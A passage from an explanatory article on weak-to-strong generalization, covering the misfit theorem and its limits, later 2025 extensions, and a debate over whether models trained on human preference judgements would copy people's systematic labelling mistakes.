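The proof represents each possible prediction rule as a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. Training picks the point nearest to the supervisor from the set of rules available to the student. The theorem assumes that this set contains the true rule and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

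The lines from the student's point to the supervisor and to the true rule must meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the angle were smaller, a short step towards the true rule would bring the student closer to the supervisor, so the student couldn't be at the nearest point. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the true rule is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which is the inequality above.

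Training only the last, linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity assumption. The assumption that the student can represent the true rule is harder to satisfy. Charikar and colleagues relax it in a second theorem, which also allows for a finite training set but has extra error terms.

Those terms can be large in practice. The researchers predicted chemical properties of molecules on three datasets, with eight supervisors of different sizes for each. In all 24 cases, the student's average error was higher than the supervisor's error minus the misfit. For some supervisors this difference was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The difference was still fairly useful for choosing a supervisor, since the supervisor with the smallest difference produced the best student on two of the three datasets.

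Misfit is a good sign only if the student is the better model. When Charikar and colleagues had a strong model supervise a weak one, the misfit closely matched the accuracy lost, because the student was failing to fit labels that were mostly right.

The theorem also doesn't cover classification. With two classes, whenever the student and supervisor disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 10 percent of examples, the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 10 points above the supervisor's to 10 points below it. Burns and colleagues' experiments show that the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes affects whether the student does better or worse.

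Later work has loosened some of these restrictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the idea to other measures of error. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) drop the convexity assumption and relate the expected gain to the expected misfit. They find improvement more likely when the student approximates a kind of average over possible teachers instead of a single teacher with its particular errors. This resembles the majority vote of samplers, in which individual mistakes cancelled out. For cross-entropy, their analysis suggests that more confident student predictions can help, which is consistent with the success of Burns and colleagues' method.

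*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyses simple models in which a student outperforms its teacher. The student can do so through stronger regularisation, which lets it ignore noise that the teacher fitted, or through a form of regularisation better suited to the task. In another model, the student learns easy features from the teacher and draws harder ones from its own earlier training. Chen and colleagues' 2019 networks lacked this last advantage because they learned everything from the noisy labels.

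### Will models see past human mistakes?

Companies often train chatbots on people's judgements of which answer is better. One worry is that people make predictable mistakes, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A model that learns to predict human judgements would learn these mistakes as well.

In online debates about AI alignment, some people have cited Rolnick and colleagues as evidence against this worry. They argue that if networks can learn digits from almost entirely random labels, or from labels that favour one wrong digit, they may also learn correctly despite the errors of human judges.

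Critics reply that the right digit was still the most common label in those cases. When one wrong digit became equally common, accuracy fell from nearly 90 percent to about 50. This is expected if the network predicts the most common label, because at a tie it can only pick one of the two. Such a network should also repeat a mistake that most people make.

The other side answers that mislabelling a digit the same way 40 percent of the time is also a regular, easily described mistake. But a network that has learned exactly how often such a mistake occurs still gives the right answer until the mistake becomes the most common label, so its accuracy need not fall steadily as the mistake becomes more common, as the other side argues it should.

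The two sides also interpret Burns and colleagues' results differently. One critic estimated from the paper's charts that a typical supervisor was right on 60 percent of examples, and that the student agreed with about 90 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 34 percent of examples, made up of 6 percent where it rejected a right answer and 28 percent where it repeated the supervisor's mistake.

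That overstates the copying, because two models trained on correct labels would also make some of the same mistakes on examples that are hard for both. The best evidence for optimism is that larger students shared fewer of the supervisor's errors. But in the experiment where students could easily predict the supervisor's mistakes, they hardly improved on the supervisor. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human behaviour, which would make human errors easier to copy than those of a small language model.

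The critics have the better argument about the digit experiments, because those experiments don't suggest that a network can learn the right answer when most labellers make the same mistake. When people compare only two answers, even random mistakes can't cancel out once half of the preferences are wrong.

A model with extensive earlier training may still do better than its labels, as Burns and colleagues' student models did. How much the earlier training helps depends on how often most people agree on the wrong answer. This was rare for the human-labelled photographs in CIFAR-10N, but it could be far more common when people judge long technical answers, which is much harder than recognising a cat.
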